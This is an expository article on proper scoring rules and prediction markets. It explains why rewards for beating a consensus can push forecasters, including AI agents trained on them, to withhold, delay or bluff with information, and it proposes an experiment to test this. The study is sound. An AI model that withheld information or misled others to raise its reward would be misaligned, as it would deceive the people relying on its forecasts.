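# When accuracy rewards teach agents to withhold or time the release of information

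## What does it mean to pay an agent for beating a consensus?

An accuracy reward is a payment, or a grade that works like one, that increases as a forecast gets closer to the outcome. Weather and economic forecasters have long used such rewards, and AI developers now train and grade language models with them. Many of these rewards are larger when the forecaster is more accurate than a consensus, the public forecast used for comparison. The consensus may be a market price, a crowd average or the forecasts of rivals. For example, as Ban (2018) describes in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, dozens of stock analysts may cover one large company, and finance websites publish a consensus of their earnings estimates, which every analyst can see and react to.

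An agent can beat a consensus by learning more than the crowd or by withholding what it already knows.

In *How a French Whale Made $85 Million off Trump's Win*, Joe Nocera describes a trader with the pseudonym Théo who had bet $30 million on Donald Trump before the 2024 US election. He placed the bets on Polymarket, a prediction market, where people trade shares that pay a fixed sum (say $1) if an event happens, so a share's price can be read as a probability. In mid-October Théo hired the polling firm YouGov to ask people in three swing states how they thought their neighbours would vote. The major pollsters were forecasting a dead heat. When the answers came in at the end of the month, Théo raised his stake to $80 million. He told Nocera about the poll after the election.

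Anyone who holds such a poll can publish it now, later or never. Publishing at once would improve the public forecast, but if readers believed the poll, it would also raise the price of Trump shares before the poll's owner had finished buying. A winning share earns $1 minus its purchase price, so each one-cent rise would reduce the owner's profit on later purchases by one cent per share. Publishing after the last purchase, or never publishing, would not reduce that profit. Théo therefore had a financial reason to keep quiet while he was buying. He also wanted anonymity, which could keep someone quiet even without the financial reason.

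### Scoring a probability

Take first a forecaster whom nobody compares with anyone. An event happens (Y = 1) or does not (Y = 0), and a probability forecast is a number p between 0 and 1. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the squared error (p − Y)². In this form it is a loss, so lower is better. If the true probability is q, the loss is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q. The expected loss is therefore

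q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The term q(1 − q) comes from the event's own uncertainty, and no report can change it. The term (p − q)² is the price of reporting something other than q. With q = 0.8, a report of 0.8 has an expected loss of 0.16, a report of 0.9 has 0.17, and a report of 0.5 has 0.25. Forecasters do not know the true probability, of course, but the algebra is the same if q stands for what the forecaster believes. (Brier's original version adds up the squared errors over all outcomes, which for a yes-or-no event just doubles the number.)

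The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so it is log p if the event occurs and log(1 − p) if it does not. Higher scores are better, and with base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. The score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting website that bases all its scores on the logarithm, gives the example of a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9%. In natural-log units, the move raises the score by about 0.009 if the forecaster is right and lowers it by 2.3 if not.

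Both scores are proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster who believes q maximizes their expected score by reporting q, and as strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. Many sensible-looking rules are not proper. For example, suppose the score is the probability given to the correct answer, and the question is whether a fair die will show a six. Metaculus calculates that the honest report of 17% averages 0.72, while a report of 5% averages 0.80. The definition considers only expected payment, so it covers risk-neutral forecasters but not those who would accept a lower average for a steadier income.

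### Three forms of pay

An absolute score depends only on an agent's own forecast and the outcome. For example, Metaculus' Baseline score rescales the log score so that a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100. Developers use absolute scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that score higher. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes training with the negative Brier score as the reward, and cites a 14-billion-parameter model that matched larger frontier models in accuracy and was better calibrated.

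Pay can also depend on improvement over a market price. The standard design is the market scoring rule from Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003). Hanson wanted to fix a weakness of ordinary betting markets, where nobody will bet against the one person who knows something if everyone else knows they are uninformed, so the information stays private. A market scoring rule always maintains a current forecast, which anyone may replace. A trader who changes the forecast from r₀ to r₁ receives the score of r₁ minus the score of r₀ once the outcome is known. In effect, each trader pays the previous trader's score and collects their own from the next trader.

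These payments telescope. If traders move the forecast from r₀ to r₁, then r₂, and so on to r_T, the total payout is

[s(r₁) − s(r₀)] + [s(r₂) − s(r₁)] + … + [s(r_T) − s(r_{T−1})] = s(r_T) − s(r₀),

because every intermediate score appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The patron who funds the market thus pays only for the distance between the first forecast and the last, however many people traded in between. As Hanson (2007) shows in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, the patron's expected cost in the logarithmic version is at most the entropy of the starting forecast, a measure of its uncertainty, times a scale factor b that sets the size of the stakes. A yes-or-no market that opens at 0.5 with b = 1 can cost the patron one bit and no more.

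Evaluators of AI systems have adopted the same comparison without the market. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) grades language-model forecasters by the log of the probability they gave to the actual outcome minus the log of the probability the market gave it at the time. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses a cruder measure, the average return from staking $1 in each market on the side that is the better buy according to the model's forecast. When both sides cost 50 cents, forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 lead to the same bet. An honest forecast still maximizes the expected return, but many exaggerated forecasts do equally well, so the measure is proper but not strictly proper.

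The remaining form is a relative score, which compares the agent with its rivals. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, centred each forecaster's payment on the average payment to the others. In the simplest version, the forecaster earns their own proper score minus the average score of everyone else. Metaculus' Peer score does this with log scores, and its values always sum to zero across all participants on a question. A later section covers prizes for finishing first, which are a different contract and create their own distortions.

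These all differ from paying an agent to agree with the consensus. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) trained models using the prices of high-volume prediction markets as the ground truth, on the grounds that single outcomes are too noisy a signal. A model under that reward does best by guessing the price, so it gains nothing from information that the price doesn't reflect.

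### A worked example in bits

Suppose a logarithmic market stands at 0.5 and a trader correctly believes that the probability is 0.8. If the trader moves the price to 0.8 and the event happens, the payment is log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.678 bits. If the event does not happen, it is log₂(0.2/0.5) = −1.322 bits. The expected payment is 0.8 × 0.678 − 0.2 × 1.322 = 0.278 bits. Other moves earn less:

| New price | Payment if yes | Payment if no | Expected payment |
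|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | +0.485 | −0.737 | +0.241 |
| 0.80 | +0.678 | −1.322 | +0.278 |
| 0.90 | +0.848 | −2.322 | +0.214 |
| 0.99 | +0.986 | −5.644 | −0.340 |

Metaculus' Baseline score produces the same figures times 100, since it also compares forecasts with a fixed 50%. A forecaster who believes 80% and reports it expects +28. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010) give the general formula in *Gaming Prediction Markets*. The expected profit from moving a logarithmic market to one's belief is b times the relative entropy between the belief and the old price, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero only when the two coincide, so an agent that knows only what the price already reflects expects no profit.

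### When the agent can move the yardstick

All the comparative payments built on proper scores have the form S(report) − S(consensus). If the agent can't change the consensus, the consensus's expected score is a constant from the agent's point of view. Subtracting a constant doesn't change which report is best, so honesty remains optimal, even when the rivals know more than the agent does. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) prove the same result in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* for a prize lottery whose odds follow the relative score.

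Subtraction matters because multiplying or dividing by other people's results can break properness. Witkowski and colleagues imagine multiplying a forecaster's proper score by a rival's report. If the rival always knows the outcome, they report 0% when the event won't happen, so the forecaster earns nothing in that case and should report 100% whatever they believe. Meteorologists' skill scores, which divide the improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible, are also generally improper. Gneiting and Raftery note, however, that for the Brier version the gain from gaming fades as the number of independent forecasts grows.

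The proof for the relative score uses the basic model of Witkowski and colleagues, in which all forecasters report at the same time, so none can learn from another's report. The theorem covers only what forecasters put in their reports, not what they tell rivals beforehand.

The trader who believes 0.8 while the market stands at 0.5 expects to earn 0.278 bits by moving the price to 0.8. If the trader first posts part of the evidence in a public comment and other people move the price to 0.7, the expected gain from moving it to 0.8 falls to 0.037 bits. If the comment contains all the evidence and other people move the price straight to 0.8, the trader earns nothing. Under an absolute log score, the comment would not lower the trader's expected score, because a forecaster who reports 0.8 expects −0.722 bits whether or not the crowd agrees. The forum post *Challenges in evaluating forecaster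 performance* makes the same complaint about competition for relative rank, in which forecasters do better by guarding new evidence than by sharing it.

Scored reports can leak information too. Take a trader who moves a market twice, with somebody else trading in between. The trader's total payment is

[s(r₁) − s(r₀)] + [s(r₃) − s(r₂)],

where r₁ and r₃ are the trader's own reports and r₂ is the other person's. An honest r₁ maximises the expected value of the first bracket. But the other person sees r₁ before choosing r₂, and the better r₂ is, the less the second bracket pays. A myopic agent, one that maximises only the payment for its current report, ignores this and reports honestly. A forward-looking agent, which also counts how its current report changes its later payments, may not.

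Ban gives an example in which the public wants to know a number x. Every signal about it equals x + ε or x − ε with equal chance, where ε is also unknown, so x can be worked out only from two different signals, as their midpoint. An expert gets a private signal on Sunday, the public gets one on Monday, the expert gets another on Tuesday, and x becomes public on Wednesday. If the expert reports honestly on Sunday, the market has a 50% chance of working out x on Monday, and the expert has only a 25% chance of being the one to announce it on Tuesday. If the expert says nothing on Sunday, that 25% rises to 75%, because the expert can then work out x on Tuesday unless all three signals are identical. Under the logarithmic rule, or any other that pays enough for an exact answer, the expert should not report honestly on Sunday.

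Hanson acknowledged in an endnote to the 2003 paper that its argument for honesty leaves out a report's influence on later reports. Hanson replied that if the market ever settles, so that nobody expects further changes, its forecast should match what each trader would report to a simple scoring rule. That may well be right about the final price, but it doesn't limit how long the price takes to get there, and in Ban's example the delay is the only harm. The second bracket also doesn't always favour waiting, because another trader may take the profit first. Chen and Waggoner (2017) show in *Informational Substitutes* that whether traders do better to wait or to trade early depends on whether their pieces of information are substitutes, each worth less once the others are known, or complements, each worth more. The next section explains this result.

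### Silence has several causes

Ban's expert can depart from prompt honesty in different ways. The expert withholds the Sunday signal if they could reveal it but never do, and delays if they keep it until Tuesday because Tuesday pays better. The expert bluffs if they report on Sunday as though the signal had pointed the other way, hoping to profit later by correcting the misled market. Chen and colleagues define bluffing as betting against one's own information to deceive later traders. Their benchmark for honesty, truthful betting, requires traders to move the price all the way to their belief immediately, so even a partial move in the right direction falls short.

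An expert who received no signal on Sunday would also say nothing, so the public record doesn't show whether a silent expert was withholding information or had none. To conclude that an agent withheld information, an observer needs separate evidence that the agent had it and had a way to reveal it. This evidence is hard to get for human traders but should be easier to get for artificial agents, since an experimenter can choose exactly what each one sees.

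Even a proven case of withholding does not show that the payment rule caused it. A rule gives an incentive to withhold when silence has a higher expected payment than prompt disclosure, which algebra can often establish before any agent has acted. Finding out whether agents do withhold requires observation, and showing that they learned to do so from the incentive requires a comparison. A benchmark score such as the one in *Forecast-Dojo* gives a model no incentive until somebody trains or selects models on it, and even then past market prices are a fixed record that no forecast can move. A direct test would train two copies of the same agent in a setting where disclosures move the consensus, one on an absolute score and the other on that score minus the consensus's score, and compare how much each reveals and how soon. If both withhold equally, the cause is probably something other than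 being scored against the consensus.

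## When does a prediction market reward waiting?

The smallest market scoring rule game in which waiting can be profitable has two traders and three trades. Alice trades, Bob trades, Alice trades again, and the market closes. Chen and colleagues built most of their 2010 results on this game. Before trading starts, Alice and Bob each see a private signal. Both know how likely each combination of signals and outcome is. The market opens at the prior, which is the event's probability before anyone sees a signal. Payments follow the logarithmic rule with a scale factor of 1, so profits are measured in bits. Both traders care only about expected profit.

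With her first trade, Alice can move the price to her true belief, move it part of the way, leave it alone, or bluff. To predict her choice, game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no trader can raise their expected profit by changing only their own strategy. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, traders must also respond sensibly to moves that nobody expected.

### Honest last trades and a fixed total

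At their last trade, a trader can no longer change their earlier payments or the price they are about to replace, and they lose nothing if others learn from their report, since they will never trade again. Like a myopic agent, they therefore do best by reporting honestly. Chen and Waggoner present this as a well-known lemma, and it holds in every equilibrium with any number of traders. So Alice may delay, but she has no reason to leave the market with her information still private.

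Bob has only one trade, so he moves the price to his belief. Suppose Alice can infer his signal from this move. She then knows both signals, and her last trade sets the price to the pooled forecast, the probability of the event given both signals. Because the payments telescope, Alice and Bob together receive the score of the pooled forecast minus the score of the prior. Alice's first trade cancels out of this total and affects only how they share it.

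Alice therefore does best when Bob earns as little as possible. If she trades honestly the first time, she earns what her signal is worth on its own, Bob earns what his signal adds to hers, and her last trade earns nothing. If she doesn't move the price in her first trade, Bob earns what his signal is worth on its own, and Alice earns what hers adds to his. When the two signals are equally good, she earns more by trading honestly at first if a signal is worth more alone than when added to the other, and more by waiting if it is worth less alone.

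### Two bits that are both needed

Let Alice and Bob each see an independent fair bit, 0 or 1, and let the event happen exactly when both bits are 1, so its prior probability is 1/4. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p is its entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which here is H(0.25) = 0.811 bits. Alice's and Bob's bits together determine whether the event happens, so the traders have 0.811 bits to share.

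A trader who sees a 0 knows that the event won't happen, which leaves no uncertainty. A trader who sees a 1 puts the probability at 0.5, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. On average half a bit remains, so the first piece of information is worth 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311, and the second is worth the remaining 0.5.

The payments also show that Alice does better by waiting. If she trades honestly right away and has a 0, she moves the price from 0.25 to 0 and earns log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415. If she has a 1, she moves it to 0.5, which earns 1 bit if the event happens and loses 0.585 if it doesn't, or 0.208 on average. Averaged over the two cases, she earns 0.311. If she waits instead, half the time Bob has a 0 and moves the price to 0, and she has nothing to add. The other half of the time he moves it to 0.5, and she earns exactly one bit by moving it to 0 or 1. Waiting therefore earns her 0.5 on average.

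A partial leak would also cost her money. Let α be the probability that Bob gives to Alice having a 1 after her first trade. The event then has probability α/2 from the public's point of view, and if Alice leaves the price there, Bob expects to earn

H(α/2) − ½H(α).

Any other price would give Bob extra profit. At this price, his profit is 0 at α = 0, 0.311 at α = ½ and 1 at α = 1, and it is convex in α. Because Bob knows Alice's strategy, α must average ½ whatever she does. A move that sometimes raises α and sometimes lowers it therefore increases Bob's average profit and reduces Alice's by the same amount.

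Honesty in the first trade isn't stable here. If Bob trusted a move to 0.5 and had a 1 himself, he would raise the price to 1. If Alice actually had a 0, she would then move the price to 0 and collect an unlimited payment from him. Chen and colleagues solve a restricted version of the game, in which Alice's first trade must be either honest or the trade she would make with a 1. Under their formula, with fair bits, Alice bluffs one time in three when she has a 0. If Bob has a 1, he responds to a price of 0.5 by moving it only to 0.75. Alice's bluff loses 0.585 bits for certain and wins back 2 bits half the time, for an average gain of 0.415 bits, the same as she would have earned by trading honestly.

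Her expected profit in this equilibrium is 0.415 with either bit. That is more than the 0.311 that she would earn if she were always honest and Bob knew it, but less than the 0.5 from waiting, which the restricted game forbids. In the unrestricted game she leaves the price alone. Gao, Zhang and Chen, in *What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* (2013), construct an equilibrium for independent signals by specifying how Bob responds to every price that Alice might leave. In the two-bit game, their formula has a Bob with a 1 respond to a price of r by moving it to 3r/(1 + 2r). Alice's expected profit is then

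0.415 + ½ log₂[(1 − r)(1 + 2r)],

whichever bit she has. It peaks at 0.5 when r = 0.25, the opening price.

### Two signals that overlap

Now suppose the event is the result of a fair coin toss that has already happened. Alice and Bob each get a signal about it that is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The prior is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. One signal moves the probability to 0.8 or 0.2, which leaves H(0.8) = 0.722 bits. Speaking first therefore earns 0.278, as in the previous section's worked example.

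The two signals agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The pooled forecast is then 0.64/0.68 = 0.941 for the side they favour, which leaves 0.323 bits of uncertainty. They conflict with probability 0.32, which returns the forecast to 0.5 and leaves 1 bit. The average is 0.68 × 0.323 + 0.32 × 1 = 0.539 bits, so the second signal is worth 0.722 − 0.539 ≈ 0.182 bits.

| | Profit from speaking first | Profit from speaking second |
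|---|---|---|
| Event needs both fair bits | 0.311 | 0.500 |
| Two signals, each right 80% of the time | 0.278 | 0.182 |

This time Alice does best by reporting honestly right away. To show that no partial leak does better, Chen and colleagues rewrite Bob's profit as the uncertainty about his signal given Alice's move, minus the uncertainty about his signal given the outcome. Alice can't affect the second quantity, which is 0.722 bits. The first is 1 bit if she stays silent and 0.904 if she is honest, so Bob's profit is 0.278 or 0.182. An observer can't learn more about Bob's signal from a noisy or partial report than from Alice's own signal, so honesty leaves Bob with the smallest profit.

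Bluffing fails too. Suppose Bob expects Alice to trade honestly, but she moves the price to 0.2 instead of 0.8 when her signal points to yes. She expects to lose 0.922 bits on that trade and win back 0.809 by correcting the price after Bob has traded. Her expected net loss is 0.113 bits, whereas honesty would have given her an expected gain of 0.278 bits.

The two games differ in how Alice's signal relates to Bob's. In the coin-toss game, if Alice has a yes signal, Bob probably has one too, so if she waits, he is likely to take much of the profit she could take now. In the two-bit game, her bit is independent of his and becomes more valuable after he moves.

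### Substitutes and complements

Chen and Waggoner turn this contrast into a general theory. Let V(X) be the expected score of someone who knows X and reports honestly. A signal B is worth V(X and B) − V(X) to someone who already knows X. Signals are substitutes if this value falls as X includes more information, and complements if it rises. Their example is a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a look at the sky are substitutes, since each adds less once the commuter has the other. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is likely when the two are close, and the commuter needs both to know whether they are.

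A trader does not have to reveal a signal in full. Alice could round hers off or add random noise, and the definition has to cover such cases. Signals are strong substitutes if the value of B falls or stays level even when only part of another signal, or a noisy version of it, is added to X. They are strict substitutes if the value always falls. Strong and strict complements are defined the same way, except that the value rises instead of falling.

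Traders learn from each other only through prices, so signals must also be distinguishable. This means that any two different sets of observations, held by the same group of traders, lead to different probabilities for the event. If a trader sets an honest price, the others can then infer exactly what that trader saw. Under this condition, Chen and Waggoner prove two theorems.

The "all-rush" theorem covers strict, strong substitutes. For any set of traders and any order of trading, every equilibrium has each trader report honestly before the next newcomer's first chance to trade. The final newcomer only has to report before the market closes, because no newcomer follows. The "all-delay" theorem covers strict, strong complements. With traders ordered by when they make their last trade, in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium each trader reveals nothing until the previous one has finished.

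The proof of the all-rush theorem works backwards from the market's close. Suppose a trader holds back some information now and plans to reveal it in a later trade. By then the price will reflect other traders' information, so when the traders' signals are substitutes, the withheld information will be worth less. The trader would earn more by revealing everything now and never trading again, whatever the others do afterwards.

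With complements, the argument is reversed. A trader who reveals information early would gain by withholding it until others have revealed theirs. But that gain depends on the others revealing their information in the meantime, so the all-delay theorem needs perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which rules out threats that nobody would carry out.

Both theorems have converses. If signals are distinguishable but not strong substitutes, some signal B is worth less on top of a fragment of A than on top of all of A. In the three-trade game where Alice holds A and Bob holds B, Alice won't reveal all of A at the start, because revealing only the fragment leaves Bob with less of a fixed total. The same construction shows that signals that are not strong complements allow a market without full delay. Each converse shows that at least one such market exists, but not that every market with such signals behaves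 the same way.

Neither worked example satisfies distinguishability. In the coin toss, conflicting signals give a forecast of 0.5 whichever trader has the yes, and in the two-bit game, a single 0 makes the other bit irrelevant. The calculations still hold because Alice needs only the pooled forecast, not Bob's signal itself, and his move always gives her enough information to compute it.

Many real bodies of information are neither substitutes nor complements. Chen and Waggoner describe two traders who each know the same fact about one question and hold one half of the answer to another. Each trader benefits from revealing the shared fact at once and holding back the half-answer. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, cite their own earlier work, in which a trader with even a single bit would like to release part of it immediately and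 the rest last. An observer who saw such a trader move the price early could easily conclude, wrongly, that the trader had nothing left to reveal.

Chen and Waggoner also apply this reasoning to contests in which participants take turns improving a shared machine-learning model. Each participant earns the reduction in the model's error on test data, which is equivalent to the market's payment. They apply it as well to question-and-answer forums where each person may post once. If the winning answer is the one that lifts the asker's knowledge past a random threshold, people whose pieces of information are substitutes hurry to post, while people whose pieces are complements wait for others to go first.

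### Which signals overlap?

Chen and colleagues had earlier worked out two broad cases for the logarithmic rule. In one, signals are conditionally independent, meaning that they are independent once the outcome is known. In their example, a batch of products is made from either good or bad materials. A product breaks in its first month with probability 0.01 if the materials are good and 0.1 if they are bad, and each buyer sees only whether their own product broke. The quality of the materials is already fixed, and each signal is a separate effect of it. When signals are conditionally independent, honest trading at the first opportunity is the only equilibrium, as long as every signal is informative and different signals lead to different beliefs.

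In the other case, signals are independent before the outcome is known, and together they help determine it. One suggested example is an election in which each voter knows only their own vote. Honest trading is then not an equilibrium if anyone trades more than once. The proof compares the loss from a bluff with the later gain. When Alice moves the price to the belief she would have with a different signal, she loses the relative entropy between her true belief and the pretended one. After Bob combines his signal with the false one, she corrects the price and earns the relative entropy between the true and false pooled forecasts.

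Because her signal tells her nothing about Bob's, both of her beliefs are averages of the corresponding pooled forecasts, with the same weights. Relative entropy is convex, so the distance between these two averages is less than the average distance between the forecasts, and she gains more from the bluff than she loses. In the coin-toss game, her signal does predict Bob's, so the weights differ and this argument fails.

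The timing choice is clearest in a variant where each trader may trade only once and Alice decides, after seeing her signal, who goes first. In equilibrium, she goes first if the signals are conditionally independent and has Bob go first if they are independent, whatever her signal is.

The two cases exclude each other when signals are informative, but they don't cover everything, and the classification depends on the scoring rule as well as the signals. Chen and Waggoner prove that conditionally independent signals are always strong substitutes under the logarithmic rule, and then give a counterexample for the quadratic rule, another name for Brier scoring. Take an event with a 90% prior and two conditionally independent signals that are each right 80% of the time. One signal against the event lowers its probability only to 69%, but two lower it to 36%. The expected gains are:

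| Scoring rule | Gain from one signal | Further gain from the other |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (bits) | 0.105 | 0.085 |
| Brier | 0.0152 | 0.0190 |

With the same evidence and the same two traders, the logarithmic market rewards trading first, while the Brier market rewards trading second. Both rules are strictly proper, so testing whether they elicit honest one-off forecasts would not reveal this difference. Independent signals are complements under both rules.

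### The race to be last

The results of Chen and colleagues on independent signals left open what traders would do instead of being honest. Gao and colleagues answered this for markets with a fixed number of trades in an order that everyone knows. In every equilibrium, traders reveal their signals in the order of their last trades. Suppose the trading order is Carol, Alice, Bob, Alice, Carol, Bob, Carol. Alice reveals her signal by the fourth trade, which is her last. Bob holds his back at the third trade and reveals it at the sixth. Carol holds hers back at the first and fifth trades and reveals it at the seventh.

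Alice may reveal her signal at her first trade or her second, and she earns the same either way, because nobody else will reveal anything until she has finished. The equilibria differ only in choices of this kind. In the slowest, every trader reveals nothing until their last trade, and Gao and colleagues call it "arguably the worst" for collecting information. They also consider traders who choose when to trade. With n trading slots and m traders, the paper's results suggest that nobody would reveal anything in the first n − m slots.

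Many real markets have no agreed last trade, because anyone can trade again before the close. For independent signals, Chen and colleagues prove that no equilibrium of such a market reveals all the traders' information after a finite number of trades. If one did, the last two informative trades, by Alice and then Bob, would both have to be honest. But Alice could trade again after Bob, and in that three-trade game she prefers to bluff first and then come back. The theorem assumes that each trader's signal always matters, whatever the others have seen. Chen and colleagues respond with a discounted market scoring rule, examined in a later section, which shrinks the payments for later trades.

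When traders' signals are conditionally independent, they still trade honestly without a deadline. Open-ended trading therefore does damage only when traders can trade repeatedly and their information becomes more valuable as others reveal theirs.

### Slow prices and stuck prices

Even if a market never fully reveals its traders' information, its price may get arbitrarily close to the pooled forecast. Chen and colleagues measure the remaining distance by the expected relative entropy between the pooled forecast and the current price. They show that the expected profit from each trade equals the fall in this distance, so the distance that remains is the expected profit still available. In the two-bit game, the distance stays at 0.811 while Alice waits, drops to 0.5 when Bob trades, and reaches 0 when Alice returns.

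That money gives someone a reason to act, provided at least one trader can see a way to earn it. In *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, Ostrovsky (2012) formalizes this condition. He calls a security separable if, roughly, for every prior that leaves some doubt about its value, at least one trader might receive a signal that is informative by itself. He studies markets in which a fixed set of traders take turns infinitely many times before a closing time, at ever shorter intervals. If the security is separable, its price converges to the pooled forecast in every equilibrium. The theorem does not require the signals to be independent in either sense. It covers securities that pay $1 for exactly one combination of signals and nothing otherwise, as well as securities whose value is the sum of the traders' signals.

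The two-bit event pays out for exactly one combination of the bits, so Alice's silence can delay the right price but not prevent it. Together with the result on finite trades, this means that when strategic traders hold complementary information, the price can keep getting closer to the right one without ever reaching it. Ostrovsky's theorem gives no rate of convergence, however, so the forecast may become accurate too late to help someone who has to decide a week before the market closes.

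The theorem describes every equilibrium but doesn't prove that one exists. In 2013, Gao and colleagues listed the existence of equilibria in such endless market games as an open question. Small changes in the traders' private information can also destroy separability, as Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) point out.

Ostrovsky shows that if a security is not separable, there is some prior and some equilibrium in which the price never converges to the value implied by the traders' combined information. Kong and Schoenebeck give a simple example of what they call a false consensus. Alice and Bob each flip a fair coin in private, and the event happens if the results differ. Seeing one coin doesn't change the probability of the event, so both traders honestly put it at 0.5. They agree at once and the market stays at 0.5, even though the two results together determine whether the event happens.

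Both traders in this example report their full beliefs at every opportunity, so neither is strategically withholding anything, but their reports reveal nothing about their coins. Distinguishability fails because Alice can't recover Bob's coin from his price, and the traders never collect the one bit of profit that their coins are jointly worth. The problem disappears if both coins land heads 51% of the time. An honest Alice then reports 0.49 after heads and 0.51 after tails, and Bob can decode her report and learn the answer. But the market now rewards waiting, so a forward-looking Alice would prefer to let Bob report first.

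Kong and Schoenebeck prove that false consensus can't happen when signals are conditionally independent. They use the fact that a trader's expected profit from revealing a signal in a logarithmic market equals the signal's conditional mutual information with the outcome, which is the uncertainty it removes given what is already public. With conditionally independent signals, the traders' remaining information can't improve the forecast by more than the sum of what each trader could add alone. If each of n traders could add at most ε bits, all of them together could add at most nε bits. With ten traders and at most 0.01 bits each, the price is within 0.1 bits of the pooled forecast.

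This bound fails completely for other signals, as the two-coin example shows. A quiet market's price chart looks the same whether the traders have nothing left to add, are waiting for each other, or don't know how to use their information.

### People in laboratory markets

The theorems assume traders who know the full probability model, update by Bayes' rule and expect others to do the same. Real people may do none of this, so a theoretical incentive to wait doesn't show that people actually wait. Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, tested the theory with people in laboratory markets that used variants of the market scoring rule. They varied how information was distributed among participants and examined manipulation and the market's accuracy and speed.

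Gao and colleagues summarise an earlier version of the study, in which participants had either conditionally or unconditionally independent information, and the order of trading was either fixed and known to everyone or left open. When the order was fixed, behaviour matched the predictions of Chen and colleagues. Gao and colleagues take the study to suggest that behaviour depends critically on whether participants reason about what others know. The study is evidence that people can respond to the incentive, at least when the game is simple enough to think through. It is weaker evidence about ordinary prediction markets, which rarely have a fixed order of trading or a known distribution of signals.

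Jian and Sami report that markets with a fixed trading order were also more accurate. There are two possible explanations. A known order makes it easier to work out what to infer from a price change, since everyone knows who made it and what that person had already seen. It also guarantees everyone a last trade. In an open market, a trader who waits for the final moment may miss it, and the market then never receives their information.

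When traders in a laboratory market act in a fixed order, the theory predicts that strategic traders will withhold information early on but trade honestly at their last turn. Their private information should therefore be missing from the early prices but reflected in the closing one. If the closing price reflects only part of what the traders knew, strategy is a less likely cause than traders misreading each other's trades, avoiding risk or failing to see that their information was valuable. In an open market, strategy remains a possible cause because traders who wait may miss the final moments, and the closing price alone can't show whether it was responsible.

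Markets can also aggregate information poorly for other reasons, so poor aggregation alone doesn't show that traders are acting strategically. Chen and colleagues cite work by Feigenbaum and others on markets where traders are not strategic, yet aggregation is slow or fails because traders have difficulty extracting information from the price. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) study traders who have imprecise beliefs and dislike ambiguity, meaning that they avoid bets whose odds they can't estimate precisely. With such traders, even separable securities can fail to aggregate information, and the opening price, which an uninformed market maker sets, can influence how much information the market collects. Their experimental prediction markets confirmed these observations. A Bayesian trader would ignore an opening price that contains no information.

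A cleaner test would give two groups the same signals and fix the order of trading in both, but let each person trade once in one group and several times in the other. People who trade only once, at a fixed point, cannot gain by holding back, so any information missing from that group's closing price must come from errors or attitudes to risk. Strategic waiting would be the natural explanation if early prices in the repeated-trading group contained less information than the single-trade group's prices at the same point in the trading order, and if this gap appeared when the signals were complements but not when they were substitutes.

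## How do traders with inside information time their trades?

In a market scoring rule, a patron pays traders for the information they reveal. A stock exchange has no patron, so an informed trader, who knows something about an asset's value that the price does not yet reflect, can profit only if someone else loses. This gives even a trader with no informed rivals a reason to release information slowly.

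The standard theory comes from Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985). Here, an insider is anyone with exclusive information about the asset, whether or not trading on it is legal.

### One round of trading

An asset has a value v, measured relative to what everyone expected, which becomes public after trading ends. v is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The insider knows v and orders x shares, where a negative x is a sale. Noise traders, whose orders are unrelated to the asset's value, order u shares in total, and u has the same distribution as v. A market maker sees only the sum y = x + u, sets one price for everybody, and takes the other side of the trade. Competition between market makers drives their expected profit to zero, so the price equals the expected value of v given y.

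Kyle looks for an equilibrium in which both sides follow linear rules. The insider orders x = βv, where β is the trading intensity. The market maker sets the price at p = λy, where λ, the price impact, is how much one more share raises the price.

The noise orders average zero, so an insider who orders x shares expects to pay λx for each. The expected profit is

(v − λx)x.

This is largest when v − 2λx = 0, which gives x = v/(2λ) and therefore β = 1/(2λ).

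The market maker sees y = βv + u. The best estimate of v from y is y times the covariance of v and y, which is β, divided by the variance of y, which is β² + 1. Hence λ = β/(β² + 1). Combining the two conditions gives

1/(2β) = β/(β² + 1), so β² + 1 = 2β², so β = 1 and λ = 0.5.

Suppose v = 2. The insider orders two shares, expecting to pay 1 for each and make a profit of 2. Ordering either one share or three would reduce the expected profit to 1.5. The insider stops at two, although the shares are still worth twice their expected price, because a third share would raise the price of the other two.

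With β = 1, information and noise contribute equally to the variance of y, so knowing y removes β²/(β² + 1) = 1/2 of the variance of v. The insider has no later round to save information for, so the other half remains only because buying more would cost too much.

The insider's expected profit is 0.5, which equals the noise traders' expected loss. If σᵥ and σᵤ are the standard deviations of value and noise, then β = σᵤ/σᵥ, λ = σᵥ/(2σᵤ) and the expected profit is σᵥσᵤ/2. In this model, when noise traders double their orders, the insider also trades twice as much and earns twice as much, but the price stays just as informative. As noise trading shrinks towards zero, so does the profit, because without noise to hide the insider's order, the market maker could infer v from it.

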